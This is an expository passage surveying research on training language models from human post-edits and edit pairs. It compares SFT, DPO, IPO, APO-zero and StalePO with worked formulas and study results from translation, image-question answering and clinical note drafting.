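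$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,q(y \mid y')}$$

The ideal model gives each text a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-c(y)/\beta}$, where $c(y)$ is the amount of editing that people do to $y$ on average. Inserting this and the balance equation cancels the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms and leaves

$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(y) - c(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

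This is the Bradley–Terry formula that DPO relies on, with less editing counting as more reward. (The published version omits the $\beta$, which affects the scale but not the order.)

The minimum chance $\gamma$ matters for SFT. Misra and colleagues prove that one round of editing removes at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the distance between the starting model's texts and the ideal model's. SFT trains the model to write as if one such round had already happened. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, up to 90 per cent of the distance can remain, and more data won't remove it. Their guarantee for DPO doesn't involve $\gamma$, but it does require the balance equation to hold and the edit pairs to cover a wide enough range of texts.

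Effort makes $\gamma$ small. In the invented example, if the rewrite is the best text, its probability falls from 0.71 to 0.0006 as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 5. SFT then has almost no guarantee left, which supports preferring DPO when editors are busy, though this argument depends on the balance equation holding.

The theory doesn't separate value from effort. The ideal model is the one whose drafts people edit least (subject to staying near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$), so a poor draft that tired editors leave alone counts as a good one. The ideal also depends on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself. If two texts receive equal amounts of editing and the starting model is ten times as likely to write one of them, the balance equation requires people to edit towards that one ten times as readily as towards the other, but there is no obvious reason why editors should favour the texts the model is more likely to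 write.

Misra and colleagues give one worked example in which both assumptions hold. The editor can turn any of $N$ texts into any other. With ten texts and $\gamma = 0.5$, the editor produces the best text 55 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time, regardless of the draft. The example proves that the assumptions are compatible, but in it every change takes the same effort, whether the editor adds a comma or rewrites the whole text.

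### What effort does to the balance

The value-minus-effort model shows what happens when larger changes do cost more. Take an editor whose probability of choosing a text rises with its net score, as in the robot model:

$$q(y' \mid y) = \frac{e^{V(y') - \lambda E(y \to y')}}{Z(y)}, \qquad Z(y) = \sum_{z} e^{V(z) - \lambda E(y \to z)}$$

The normalising term $Z(y)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is large when good texts lie within cheap reach of $y$. Dividing the probability of an edit by that of its reverse gives

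$$\frac{q(y' \mid y)}{q(y \mid y')} = e^{V(y') - V(y)} \times e^{-\lambda\,[E(y \to y') - E(y' \to y)]} \times \frac{Z(y')}{Z(y)}$$

When effort doesn't affect the editor's choices, the second factor is 1 and $Z$ is the same for every draft, so the ratio depends only on value. The balance equation then holds for an ideal model that gives each text a probability proportional to $e^V$.

Now suppose that effort has a price but every edit costs as much as its reverse. The second factor is still 1, but the normalising terms no longer cancel. These are the ratios for the invented texts at $\lambda = 1$, with an effort of 1.5 between the light fix and the rewrite:

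| Edit | Times likelier than its reverse, free effort | Times likelier than its reverse, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft to light fix | 7.4 | 11.2 |
| Light fix to rewrite | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Draft to rewrite | 20.1 | 53.6 |

The order is right, but the differences look bigger than they are. In effect, the balance equation now holds for a different ideal model, which multiplies $e^V$ by $Z$ and so favours texts with good alternatives nearby.

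The inferred ranking can also be wrong. Suppose text A has a value of 1 and text B a value of 0.9, and B has ten equally good paraphrases that can be reached from it without effort. Moving between A and any of these eleven texts takes one unit of effort in either direction. If effort has no influence, the editor is 1.1 times as likely to change B into A as to change A into B. At $\lambda = 1$ the editor is only half as likely to do so, because an editor who starts from B can switch to any of the ten paraphrases without effort. A method that relies on the balance equation would therefore rank B above A.

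Another bias arises when an edit is easier to make than to undo. Deleting a clause is quick, but writing the same clause takes thought and typing. If the deletion takes 0.2 units of effort and the insertion 2.2, then at $\lambda = 1$ the second factor multiplies the odds of the deletion relative to the insertion by $e^2$, or about 7.4, even if the editor likes both versions equally. Training on such pairs pushes models towards texts that take little effort to reach by editing.

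These distortions are hard to detect in real data because the machine may never draft the person's version, in which case nobody can make the reverse edit.

### Simulated editors and human ones

Misra and colleagues compared complete and partial edits to test part of this theory. SFT did poorly on summaries after training on partial edits, which fits the prediction about $\gamma$ because an editor who applies only some of their preferences is less likely to reach the best text in one step.

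DPO's advantage over SFT on summaries with partial edits is less certain. Its average edit cost was 0.83, against 0.93 for SFT, but the scores varied across three training runs by ±0.06 for DPO and ±0.19 for SFT, so the difference could be chance. When another language model did the editing at test time, the scores were 0.78 for DPO and 0.77 for SFT. On emails, DPO did better than SFT with both test editors. Training on the sum of the two losses gave much better summaries than either method alone (0.21 with complete edits and 0.36 with partial ones), but on emails with partial edits it was barely better than no training.

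The partial editors also differ from people who save effort, because they select at random which preferences to apply. One simulated editor's list included an inquisitive tone, skilful foreshadowing and emojis. Over thousands of edits, random selection covers every item, so the data as a whole contain the full list. A person short of time would probably add the emojis every time and never attempt the foreshadowing, and no amount of such data would reveal that missing preference. The experiment therefore tests incomplete edits, but not edits that are incomplete in the same way each time.

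Language models may also be poor stand-ins for human editors in how much they change. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, gave six models translations from English into 54 languages and regional varieties and asked them to post-edit the text. Professionals had already edited the same translations. The models changed between 87 and 99 per cent of the segments, and the human editors changed 52 per cent. (Elsewhere the paper gives an average of 43 per cent for the humans.)

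The models also chose different segments to edit than the human editors did. Humans were slightly more likely to change a translation that followed the English closely, while every model was less likely to. These correlations are weak (0.03 for the humans and between −0.07 and −0.11 for the models), so closeness to the English explains very little about which segments each changed. Humans and models differed much more in how much they edited.

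The comparison is limited because the drafts were human translations, and editors may treat machine output differently. The instructions also called for quality and improvement, which may have encouraged the models to change something every time. But one of the six models was Qwen3-32B, and Misra and colleagues used a version of the same model as their main simulated editor. In the translation experiment, the Qwen models left only 1 to 3 per cent of the segments unchanged.

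In the value-minus-effort model, an editor who changes nearly everything appears to have a $\lambda$ close to zero. Such editors are the easiest to learn from because they leave few preferences unexpressed. A method that works on them could still fail with people who leave half of their drafts unedited. Misra and colleagues name a study with human editors as a next step.

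## Why might edit pairs be better preference data than ratings or comparisons?

The case for edit pairs is that an editor's preference may be more reliable than an annotator's, and that the changed words show what was wrong with the draft. Annotators instead rate one text, for example from 1 to 5, or choose the better of two. Anchoring, pay and effort all distort edits, but ratings and comparisons have problems too.

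### How reliable are ratings and comparisons?

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had people judge 800 English translations of German sentences from TED talks. Sixteen people rated the translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 compared them in pairs. The two translations in a pair had similar lengths but very different automatic quality scores. Some items appeared twice to test whether people agreed with themselves. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

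| Agreement (alpha) | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between people, adjusted for how each person used the scale | 0.28 | – |
| Between the most self-consistent people (8 raters, 5 comparers) | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Of people with their own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Agreement was low with both ratings and comparisons in this experiment, and Kreutzer and colleagues call the two methods comparable. Ratings came out ahead only after adjustment or filtering, and the difference between adjusted ratings and comparisons was not statistically significant. Berger and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite it as evidence that comparisons are less reliable than ratings.

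Ratings worked better than comparisons as training data. The researchers trained one program to predict the ratings and another to predict the comparisons, then used each program's scores to train a translation system. BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons.

Participants found comparisons hard when the two translations were similar or equally bad. Developers can reduce the resulting noise by asking more people. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a 2025 dataset of comparisons between language models' answers, three to five people judged each pair, and the developers kept the three judgements that agreed most. This makes the data more consistent, but it takes several people's time and may discard real differences in taste.

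### A preference by construction

Berger and colleagues argue that edits avoid this difficulty because the judgement comes first. An annotator has to choose between two finished texts, even if each has different strengths, whereas an editor decides that the draft could be better and then writes a text that improves on it. They say editing therefore gives reliable preferences "by construction".

Editors mean to improve the draft, but they don't always succeed. About 5 per cent of the edits by Koponen and Salmi's students put errors into correct text, and another 3 per cent failed to repair an existing error. A post-edit usually contains several edits, however, so one bad change needn't make the whole text worse than the draft. The post-edits that Berger and colleagues used were better than the drafts on average. XCOMET-XXL, a program that estimates translation quality, gave the German post-edits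 97.0 out of 100 and their drafts 94.5. It gave the Russian post-edits 93.8 and their drafts 91.4.

Edits can also look more reliable than they are. Most datasets have only one editor per draft, so they can't show whether editors would disagree. Koponen's 11 editors often disagreed about whether the same translation needed a change.

An experiment by Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, points to another risk, that of always labelling one source's text as preferred, although it did not involve edits. For each of 60,000 prompts, they paired an answer from a stronger language model with one from a weaker model. In one version of the dataset, the stronger model's answer always counted as preferred. In the other, a separate program judged each pair and chose the weaker model's answer about 30 per cent of the time. Huang and Goyal then trained a small Llama model with DPO on each version. Its win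 rate against GPT-4 on a standard test rose from 14.2 to 20.0 per cent with the individual judgements, but fell to 10.3 per cent with the fixed label. Models trained with the fixed label also picked up habits of the stronger model's style, such as using more emojis.

In an edit pair, the edited version is always labeled as the preferred one. Edit pairs are safer than other pairs with fixed labels because the editor has read the draft and kept most of its words. But if the editors share a habit, such as splitting long sentences, it will always appear in the preferred version, whether or not it improves the text.

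### What the changed words add

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides the difference between a preferred and a rejected text into three parts: the improvement people care about, features that tend to accompany it, and random variation in phrasing. Two independent answers to a question may differ in hundreds of words, and a single label doesn't show which differences mattered. An edit leaves most words unchanged, so a model has fewer irrelevant differences to learn from.

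They tested this with a model that answers questions about images. Annotators corrected false statements in its answers to about 1,400 prompts. Answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages, most often about which objects were in the picture. They then trained the model with a version of DPO that gives each corrected word five times the weight of an unchanged one. On 146 test questions, the share of answers containing a false statement fell from 74.7 to 55.5 per cent.

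Only half of that improvement came from the corrections, because training the model on ordinary questions about images had already lowered the share to 65.1 per cent. The extra weight on corrected words may not have helped at all, since plain DPO reached 57.5 per cent without it, a difference of about three answers.

Yu and colleagues also trained a model on 2,200 human comparisons from another project instead of their own corrections. A model trained on 200 corrections produced about as few false statements. This is the most direct evidence here that models learn more from each correction than from each comparison, but the two datasets also contained different questions and answers, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

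For pairs in general, Huang and Goyal propose measuring how much improvement there is for each unit of difference:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are a reward model's scores for the preferred and the rejected text, $e$ is the number of token edits between them, and $p$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the starting model. Across the trained models, the average DCRM of the training data had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on the test, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap $r_w - r_l$ alone.

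By this measure, changing "eventually gets" to "may get" in the appliance manual should make an excellent training pair, because two new words correct a serious error, while changing "switch" to "turn" should score close to zero, because neither word is better. But Huang and Goyal studied separately written answers that differed by hundreds of tokens, and the benefit levelled off at the top of their range. Pairs that differ by two or three words would lie far beyond that range.

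*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred text limits what DPO can achieve, that the choice of rejected text often matters less, and that two nearly identical texts provide little useful signal. If so, satisficing is a serious problem for edit pairs, because a hurried editor produces a post-edit that is only slightly better than the draft.

### Training on German and Russian post-edits

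Berger and colleagues compared training methods on the two datasets described in the first section. Editors had left 6.4 per cent of the German drafts and 56.7 per cent of the Russian ones unedited. The starting model, Tower-Base, had been trained on text in many languages but not to follow instructions.

Their preference method was IPO, whose loss in the notation used earlier is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

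They set $\beta$ to 0.1, so the target gap between $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ is 5. A fixed target makes sense when the same text wins every time the pair appears. They also tried adding the SFT loss to the IPO loss, and running SFT first. These are the XCOMET-XXL scores:

| Text or training method | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts in the dataset | 94.5 | 91.4 |
| Post-edits in the dataset | 97.0 | 93.8 |
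| Starting model | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| SFT | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| IPO | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| SFT and IPO losses added | 97.5 | 93.7 |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| SFT, then both losses added | 97.6 | 94.8 |

SFT brought the model roughly to the level of the post-edits it imitated. Adding preference training after SFT raised scores by another 0.6 points in German and 1.2 in Russian, so the drafts contain information that SFT alone doesn't use. These gains are small, and no people judged the translations. A smaller version of XCOMET was also used to decide when to stop training, which could favour some methods, but MetricX, an unrelated program, gave a similar ranking.

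IPO alone failed on Russian because the starting model could not yet do the task; the model often translated its instructions and ignored the source text. IPO trains the model only to create a gap in probability between the post-edit and the draft, so the model can meet that target while both texts remain too improbable for it to generate. IPO also had less training data than SFT, since only 4,027 of the 9,290 Russian pairs contained an edit.

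*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with corrected answers about images. DPO multiplies each update by $\sigma(\beta(\Delta_l - \Delta_w))$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as training raises the correction's log-probability relative to the draft's. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of a correction from −150 to −100 while the draft's stays the same. The multiplier drops to 0.007 and learning almost stops, although the model is still very unlikely to write the correction.

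They also fix this by running SFT on the corrected answers before starting preference training from the resulting model. With 4,800 examples, they report a further 13 per cent reduction in false statements on one benchmark compared with the best earlier method, which used 16,000. GPT-4V made the corrections, so the result supports this order of training but doesn't show that human edits would work as well.

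### Why similar texts rise and fall together

SFT on post-edits also makes the drafts more probable. Suppose a draft and its post-edit each have ten words and differ in one. If SFT raises the log-probability of each shared word by 0.1 and of the editor's new word by 1, the post-edit gains 1.9. If the replaced word loses 0.5, the draft still gains 0.4. In the Russian data, SFT raised the average log-probability per token more for the drafts than for the post-edits, slightly narrowing the gap between them.

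Preference training can instead lower the probability of both the draft and the post-edit, as IPO alone did on German. Berger and colleagues suggest that lowering the draft's probability also lowers that of the post-edit because the two are similar, or that the lost probability moves to other texts. When they ran SFT first, the post-edits ended up more probable than at the start, while the drafts stayed near their starting level or fell below it.

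*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that preference training can lower the probability of the preferred text, even when the answers are single tokens. The paper calls this likelihood displacement. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and each token has its own list. The better a token's list matches the hidden state, the higher the token's score and probability. Training the model to prefer one token to another moves the hidden state in the direction of the first token's list minus the second's. If the lists are similar, most of what they have in common cancels out. The remaining movement may do little to raise the preferred token's score while raising the score of an unrelated token.

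Here is an invented example in which the model learns to prefer "No" to "Never":

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.10 | −1 | 0.03 |
| Yes | 0.10 | +1 | 0.25 |

The DPO loss has fallen because "No" is now 22 times as probable as "Never", up from 8 times. But "No" has itself become less probable, and the opposite answer has gained the most probability.

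Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. In one small model trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while "Yes" became more probable. The effect can be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" took its place.

The logarithm in DPO's loss can make the fall worse, according to *Rethinking DPO* (2025). If the post-edit has a probability of 0.4 and the draft 0.02, lowering the draft's probability by 0.01 widens the gap in log-probability by 0.69. Raising the post-edit's probability by the same amount widens it by only 0.02. Lowering the draft's probability can therefore dominate training, and the lost probability may go to texts nobody has checked.

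For longer texts, Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the cause was a small edit distance between the two texts, which would be bad news for edit pairs. Razin and colleagues propose a different measure of similarity:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - H_w \cdot H_w$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the model's hidden states over the preferred text, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected text. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the preferred texts' probability fell, while edit distance did not predict the drop. But the pairs came from general datasets of answers to prompts, so these results may not extend to texts that differ by a word or two.

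High-scoring pairs often had a rejected text longer than the preferred one. Edit pairs fit this pattern when the editor shortens the draft. Training on corrections that delete padding might therefore be especially likely to lower the probability of the text the editor wanted, though this still needs testing on edits.

Displacement can defeat the purpose of the training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. For most requests, both texts in the pair were refusals, so lowering the probability of both made harmful answers more likely. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT loss also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. With edit pairs, strict filtering could discard most of the data, so an SFT loss is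 probably more practical.

### Small revisions with a fixed direction

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, combine small revisions with a loss that controls which way each probability moves. They had GPT-4-turbo revise 32,000 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, changing as little as possible. Their loss for cases where the revisions are better than the model's own answers is called APO-zero:

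$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\beta\Delta_w) + \sigma(\beta\Delta_l)$$

The first term of the APO-zero loss falls as the revision becomes more probable, and the second falls as the draft becomes less probable. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. If the log-probability of the revision rises by 20 and that of the draft falls by 30, the loss is −0.83. If the revision instead falls by 10 and the draft by 60, the loss is higher, at −0.27. DPO gives both outcomes the same loss because the gap between the two changes is 50 each time. Once the draft is very improbable, pushing it down further hardly reduces the APO-zero loss, so the main way to reduce it is to raise the probability of the revision.

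The researchers compared these revisions with new answers that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch, and with pairs of Llama's own answers that GPT-4-turbo had judged. They tested each model on two sets of hard questions. The figures are changes in percentage points, averaged over 18 stages of training:

| Training pairs | DPO, set 1 | DPO, set 2 | APO-zero, set 1 | APO-zero, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
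| Llama's answer and its revision | −1.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama's answer and a new GPT-4-turbo answer | −6.9 | −4.4 | −2.7 | −12.0 |
| Two answers by Llama | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

The revisions and the new answers came from the same stronger model, but only the revisions helped. This is good evidence that unnecessary differences between two texts can do harm. The advantage of APO-zero over DPO is less consistent. At the best stage of training on revisions, APO-zero gained 7.65 points on the first set and DPO gained 0.55, but on the second set APO-zero gained 5.95 and DPO 5.05. On AlpacaEval, another test, training on pairs of answers by Llama gave the largest gain.

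GPT-4-turbo's revisions were also extensive by a translator's standards. They took an average of 1,108 single-character changes, and the original and revised texts shared only 43 per cent of their combined distinct tokens. Edit pairs from people who correct only a few words may give different results.

Whether training should raise or lower the probability of the preferred text also depends on the model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues provide another loss, APO-down, that lowers the probability of both texts, and of the rejected one more. It suits models that already write better than the preferred texts, which can happen when those texts are post-edits of an outdated system's drafts. With the GPT-4-turbo revisions, which were better than Llama's answers, APO-down lowered the average score on both sets.

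### Edits in large language-model projects

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta combined comparisons with edits to train its Llama 3 models. Annotators compared answers from two models and indicated how strongly they preferred one. For some prompts, they then improved the chosen answer by editing it themselves or telling the model what to change. Meta trained its reward model on the resulting rankings, which placed the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

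The ranking gives more information than an edit pair alone, because the comparison shows which of two approaches the annotator preferred and the edit shows what was still wrong with it. Meta's published statistics don't separate edited answers from the rest, so the contribution of the edited answers is unknown. Some edited answers also contain the model's wording instead of the annotator's, because annotators could ask the model to make the changes.

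Meta's DPO training included two safeguards against the problems that similar texts cause. It ignored formatting tokens that appeared in both answers, because DPO was pushing their probability up and down at the same time. It also added an SFT loss with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop the chosen answers from losing probability.

Meta also removed pairs with similar answers. *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (Wu, Nagata and colleagues, 2024) did the same with translations, dropping pairs whose meanings a program rated as more than 0.9 similar on a scale up to 1. Such filters make sense for comparisons, where a choice between two similar texts may be close to random, but they suit edit pairs less well. Changing "eventually gets" to "may get" leaves most of the text the same, so a filter could discard the pair even though the edit corrects a serious error.

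The more recent *HelpSteer3* (2025) uses edits to teach models how to revise. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 regions contributed. Some wrote feedback on how helpful an answer was, and a separate group edited the answer to address that feedback. The developers used the data to train one model that criticises answers and another that revises them. The system can write several answers, criticise them and revise them before replying to a user.

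Editors who follow someone else's feedback may change phrases they would have kept, and keep phrases they dislike that the feedback didn't mention. Their edits are useful examples of how to act on criticism, but weaker evidence of their own preferences.

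## What do models wrongly learn from edited drafts?

A model trained on post-edits can learn more than the editor's corrections. Much of a post-edit's wording comes from the machine's draft, some of its facts may come from sources the model never received, and it may still contain errors the editor overlooked.

### Old wording in new training data

In the Amazon study described earlier, the post-edits were corrections of older systems' drafts. Dhaipule and colleagues measured how much of the old wording survives in them. For 24,220 English–Hindi segments, they compared the post-edit with the old draft and with a translation by a newer model, a 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS. They used the edit rate, which is the number of word-level changes per word, as in HTER.

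| | Old draft | Newer model's translation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean edit rate to the post-edit | 0.426 | 0.517 |
| Median edit rate to the post-edit | 0.379 | 0.500 |
| Segments in which this text is closer to the post-edit | 55.3% | 23.7% |

The remaining 21.0 per cent were ties. Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that the editors corrected the old drafts instead of translating from scratch, so the old system's words and sentence structures remained. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the newer model might differ more from any human translation, edited or not.

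A stronger test needs translations that people wrote without a draft. *Potential and Limits of Using Post-edits as Reference Translations for MT Evaluation* (Popović, Arčan and Lommel, 2016) compared such translations of 653 news sentences, mostly between German and English, with post-edits of drafts from four different systems. The post-edits differed from each other by 34 to 43 per cent, but from the unaided translations by about 70 per cent. Post-edits of drafts from similar systems were also closer to each other than post-edits of drafts from different kinds of system.

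If the newer model already phrases something better, SFT pulls it back towards the wording that the editor kept from the old draft. Dhaipule and colleagues used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test the result with seven yes-or-no checks on each segment, covering legal problems, markup, terminology, local formats, company style, accuracy and fluency.

SFT raised the share of segments that passed all seven checks by only 1.8 percentage points. Fluency improved by 12.1 points but style by only 2.0, although the researchers had selected the post-edits for their more modern, conversational style. Terminology got worse by 3.3 points. DPO made almost no difference.

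### Learning from the contrast without copying the post-edit

The researchers' own method, StalePO, uses the difference between the draft and the post-edit but treats neither as a text to imitate. With the weights they chose for their main experiment, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l) + \max(0,\, -\Delta_b), \qquad r_i = \beta\left(\Delta_i + \tfrac{1}{4}K_i\right)$$

As before, $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the post-edit and the draft since training began. $\Delta_b$ is the same change for the newer model's own translation, which the researchers sampled before training. $K_i$ measures how far the model's next-word predictions have drifted along text $i$.

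The two $\sigma$ terms are those of APO-down, the loss mentioned earlier that lowers the probability of both texts. With $\beta = 0.1$ and ignoring the drift, these terms add up to −0.68 if the log-probability of the post-edit falls by 10 and that of the draft falls by 40. If the post-edit instead rises by 10 and the draft falls by 20, the sum is −0.22, a higher and therefore worse loss, although the difference between the two changes is still 30. The model therefore moves away from whatever the editor removed without moving towards the rest of the post-edit.

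Lowering the probability of both texts is risky because they share many words with good translations. The last term, $\max(0, -\Delta_b)$, adds a penalty only when the model's own earlier translation becomes less probable.

The model can still become overconfident at some positions and less confident at others without changing a sentence's total probability. The drift term $K_i$ adds up the changes position by position so that they can't cancel out. More drift generally raises the loss.

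These are the changes from the untrained model, in percentage points:

| Training | All seven checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.8 | 2.0 | 12.1 | 1.5 |
| DPO | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Lowering both texts | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Lowering both texts, protecting the model's own translation | 7.4 | 15.4 | 16.9 | −6.4 |
| All three parts | 14.9 | 20.9 | 16.5 | −5.4 |
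| All three parts, judged by people | 13.8 | 15.9 | 37.3 | −3.5 |

No part was enough by itself. Adding only the protection term to DPO lowered the overall pass rate by 0.2 points, and adding only the drift term raised it by 0.5. For the last row, professional translators judged 2,000 of the 5,000 test segments. Their judgments confirmed the overall gain but showed a much larger improvement in fluency than the language model's judgments did.

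Accuracy also fell. Dhaipule and colleagues explain that the model simplified some passages unnecessarily. In the human evaluation, most of the accuracy loss came from minor cases of text left untranslated, while mistranslations and omissions hardly increased. For English–Turkish, where the researchers used 10,000 post-edits without selecting for style, StalePO gained 4.6 points overall and accuracy rose slightly.

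The method suits only archives where the post-edits are better than the model in some respects and worse in others. Dhaipule and colleagues say that imitating the post-edits is the better choice when they are better in every respect. A model that is already better in every respect would learn nothing useful from them.

DPO can also improve a model when the preferred texts are worse than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of answers from weaker models. SFT on the better answer of each pair lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

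It is unclear why DPO worked there and not at Amazon. Geng and colleagues found that the preferred answer can be weak but must not be much worse than the model's own answers. Amazon's post-edits may have fallen below that level, but outsiders can't check because the company doesn't allow the researchers to publish absolute pass rates. Another possible reason is that Geng and colleagues used separately written answers, whereas a post-edit repeats much of its draft and so offers a smaller contrast.

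Another of their experiments shows a danger of learning from contrast. A small Llama model initially wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings preferred over two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The pairs taught the model that more headings were better but not how many were enough. Amazon's model may have oversimplified for the same reason. The edits showed it that simpler text was better but included few examples of text that was too simple.

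More post-edits of the same old system would not fix the outdated wording, because SFT would only train the model to copy it more faithfully. Post-edits of the newer model's drafts would provide better targets, though they would be anchored to that model instead. Dhaipule and colleagues consider it too expensive to collect a fresh set for every new model.

### When the post-edit is also the answer key

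Old wording can also distort the test that decides which training method worked. Automatic scores such as BLEU compare a translation with a human reference, and companies with an archive of post-edits have a ready supply of references. Dhaipule and colleagues calculated such scores for their Hindi models. A higher BLEU and a lower edit rate mean a closer match with the post-edits:

| Training | BLEU | Edit rate (%) | Change in segments passing all checks |
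|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 51.6 | – |
| SFT | 45.8 | 50.2 | 1.8 |
| DPO | 39.1 | 50.4 | −0.4 |
| StalePO without the drift term | 41.0 | 56.8 | 7.4 |
| StalePO | 36.4 | 53.5 | 14.9 |

StalePO had the best pass rate of all the methods tested, but the worst BLEU, COMET and chrF scores and the second-worst edit rate. These metrics compare a model's output with the post-edits, which favors SFT because it trains the model to write like them. StalePO moves the model away from the post-edits, which lowers its scores even when the change follows the company's style guide. For the computer command "enter", it wrote the English word in Hindi script, as the guide requires, while the post-edits used a more formal Hindi verb. Some of the lower scores may also reflect StalePO's real loss of accuracy, which a comparison with references can't separate from a change of style.

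Ten years earlier, Popović and colleagues had found that post-edits used as references favour the system that wrote the drafts. They scored two statistical and two rule-based systems against post-edits of each system's output. These are the BLEU scores, with a score from human rankings in the last row:

| Reference | Statistical 1 | Statistical 2 | Rule-based 1 | Rule-based 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
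| Post-edits of Statistical 1 | 41.0 | 25.8 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Post-edits of Statistical 2 | 27.8 | 35.4 | 21.2 | 19.7 |
| Post-edits of Rule-based 1 | 22.4 | 19.4 | 46.6 | 25.9 |
| Post-edits of Rule-based 2 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 28.8 | 41.3 |
| Unaided translation | 12.7 | 11.4 | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Human ranking | 57.6 | 47.6 | 69.3 | 67.4 |

Each system ranked first when the reference was post-edits of its own drafts. Even Statistical 2, which people ranked last, came first by a wide margin. BLEU still misranked the systems when the reference was an unaided translation, placing Statistical 1 above both rule-based systems. A score based on character sequences did better with that reference, correlating at 0.93 with the human ranking, although a correlation across four systems is only a rough guide.

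Popović and colleagues recommend using post-edits of a good system's output as references, preferably from a system that isn't being tested, or combining several references while leaving out post-edits of poor systems. Following this advice requires some knowledge of which systems are good, which is usually what people run the test to find out.

Translations written from scratch can distort scores too. *REBEAL* (2026) reviews studies in which the ranking of systems changed with the choice of reference. Paraphrasing the references or scoring without them reduces the bias, but according to *REBEAL* neither has consistently done better than ordinary scoring with references. For post-edits of an outdated system's output, the Hindi results are a good reason to include human judges who don't see the post-edit.

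### Facts that were not in the input

An editor may add facts that can't be inferred from the model's input. Suppose a model drafts hospital notes, and in a fifth of cases the doctor adds a potassium result that arrived after the draft. The supervised fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, so the model learns to report a potassium result in about a fifth of such notes, with a value from the usual range. The sentence will look like something a doctor would write, but the model will have invented the number.

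With more edits of this kind, the model would estimate more precisely how often doctors add a potassium result and which values are common, but it would still have no way to determine the next patient's value.

Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45 per cent of edited notes in their sample of 30,000 patient encounters contain at least one such ungrounded edit, which adds something the drafting model could not have known. The notes came from more than 50 medical specialties in the United States. A language model flagged 57 per cent of them, and one of the researchers reviewed 20 notes and confirmed 80 per cent of the flags. Multiplying the two figures gives 45.6 per cent. With only 20 notes reviewed, the true rate of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent, which would put the estimate between 32 and 54 per cent. The calculation also leaves out ungrounded edits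 that the language model missed.

To decide which edits a model should learn from, Jeong and colleagues classify each atomic edit in three ways:

| Question | Categories |
|---|---|
| Does the edit change the medical content? | Clinical or non-clinical |
| Does the model's input support the change? | Grounded or ungrounded |
| Would most clinicians make the edit? | Global or personal |

Clinical edits include correcting a fact, adding an omission, cutting unimportant details, changing how certain a statement sounds, and giving more specific information, such as replacing "antibiotics" with "vancomycin". Non-clinical edits change the layout or wording. The question of whether the input supports an edit applies only to clinical edits. An edit that the input doesn't support can still be true, since the doctor may have examined the patient or spoken to a colleague. Personal edits are often about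 style, but they can also concern content, because doctors differ in how much detail they include.
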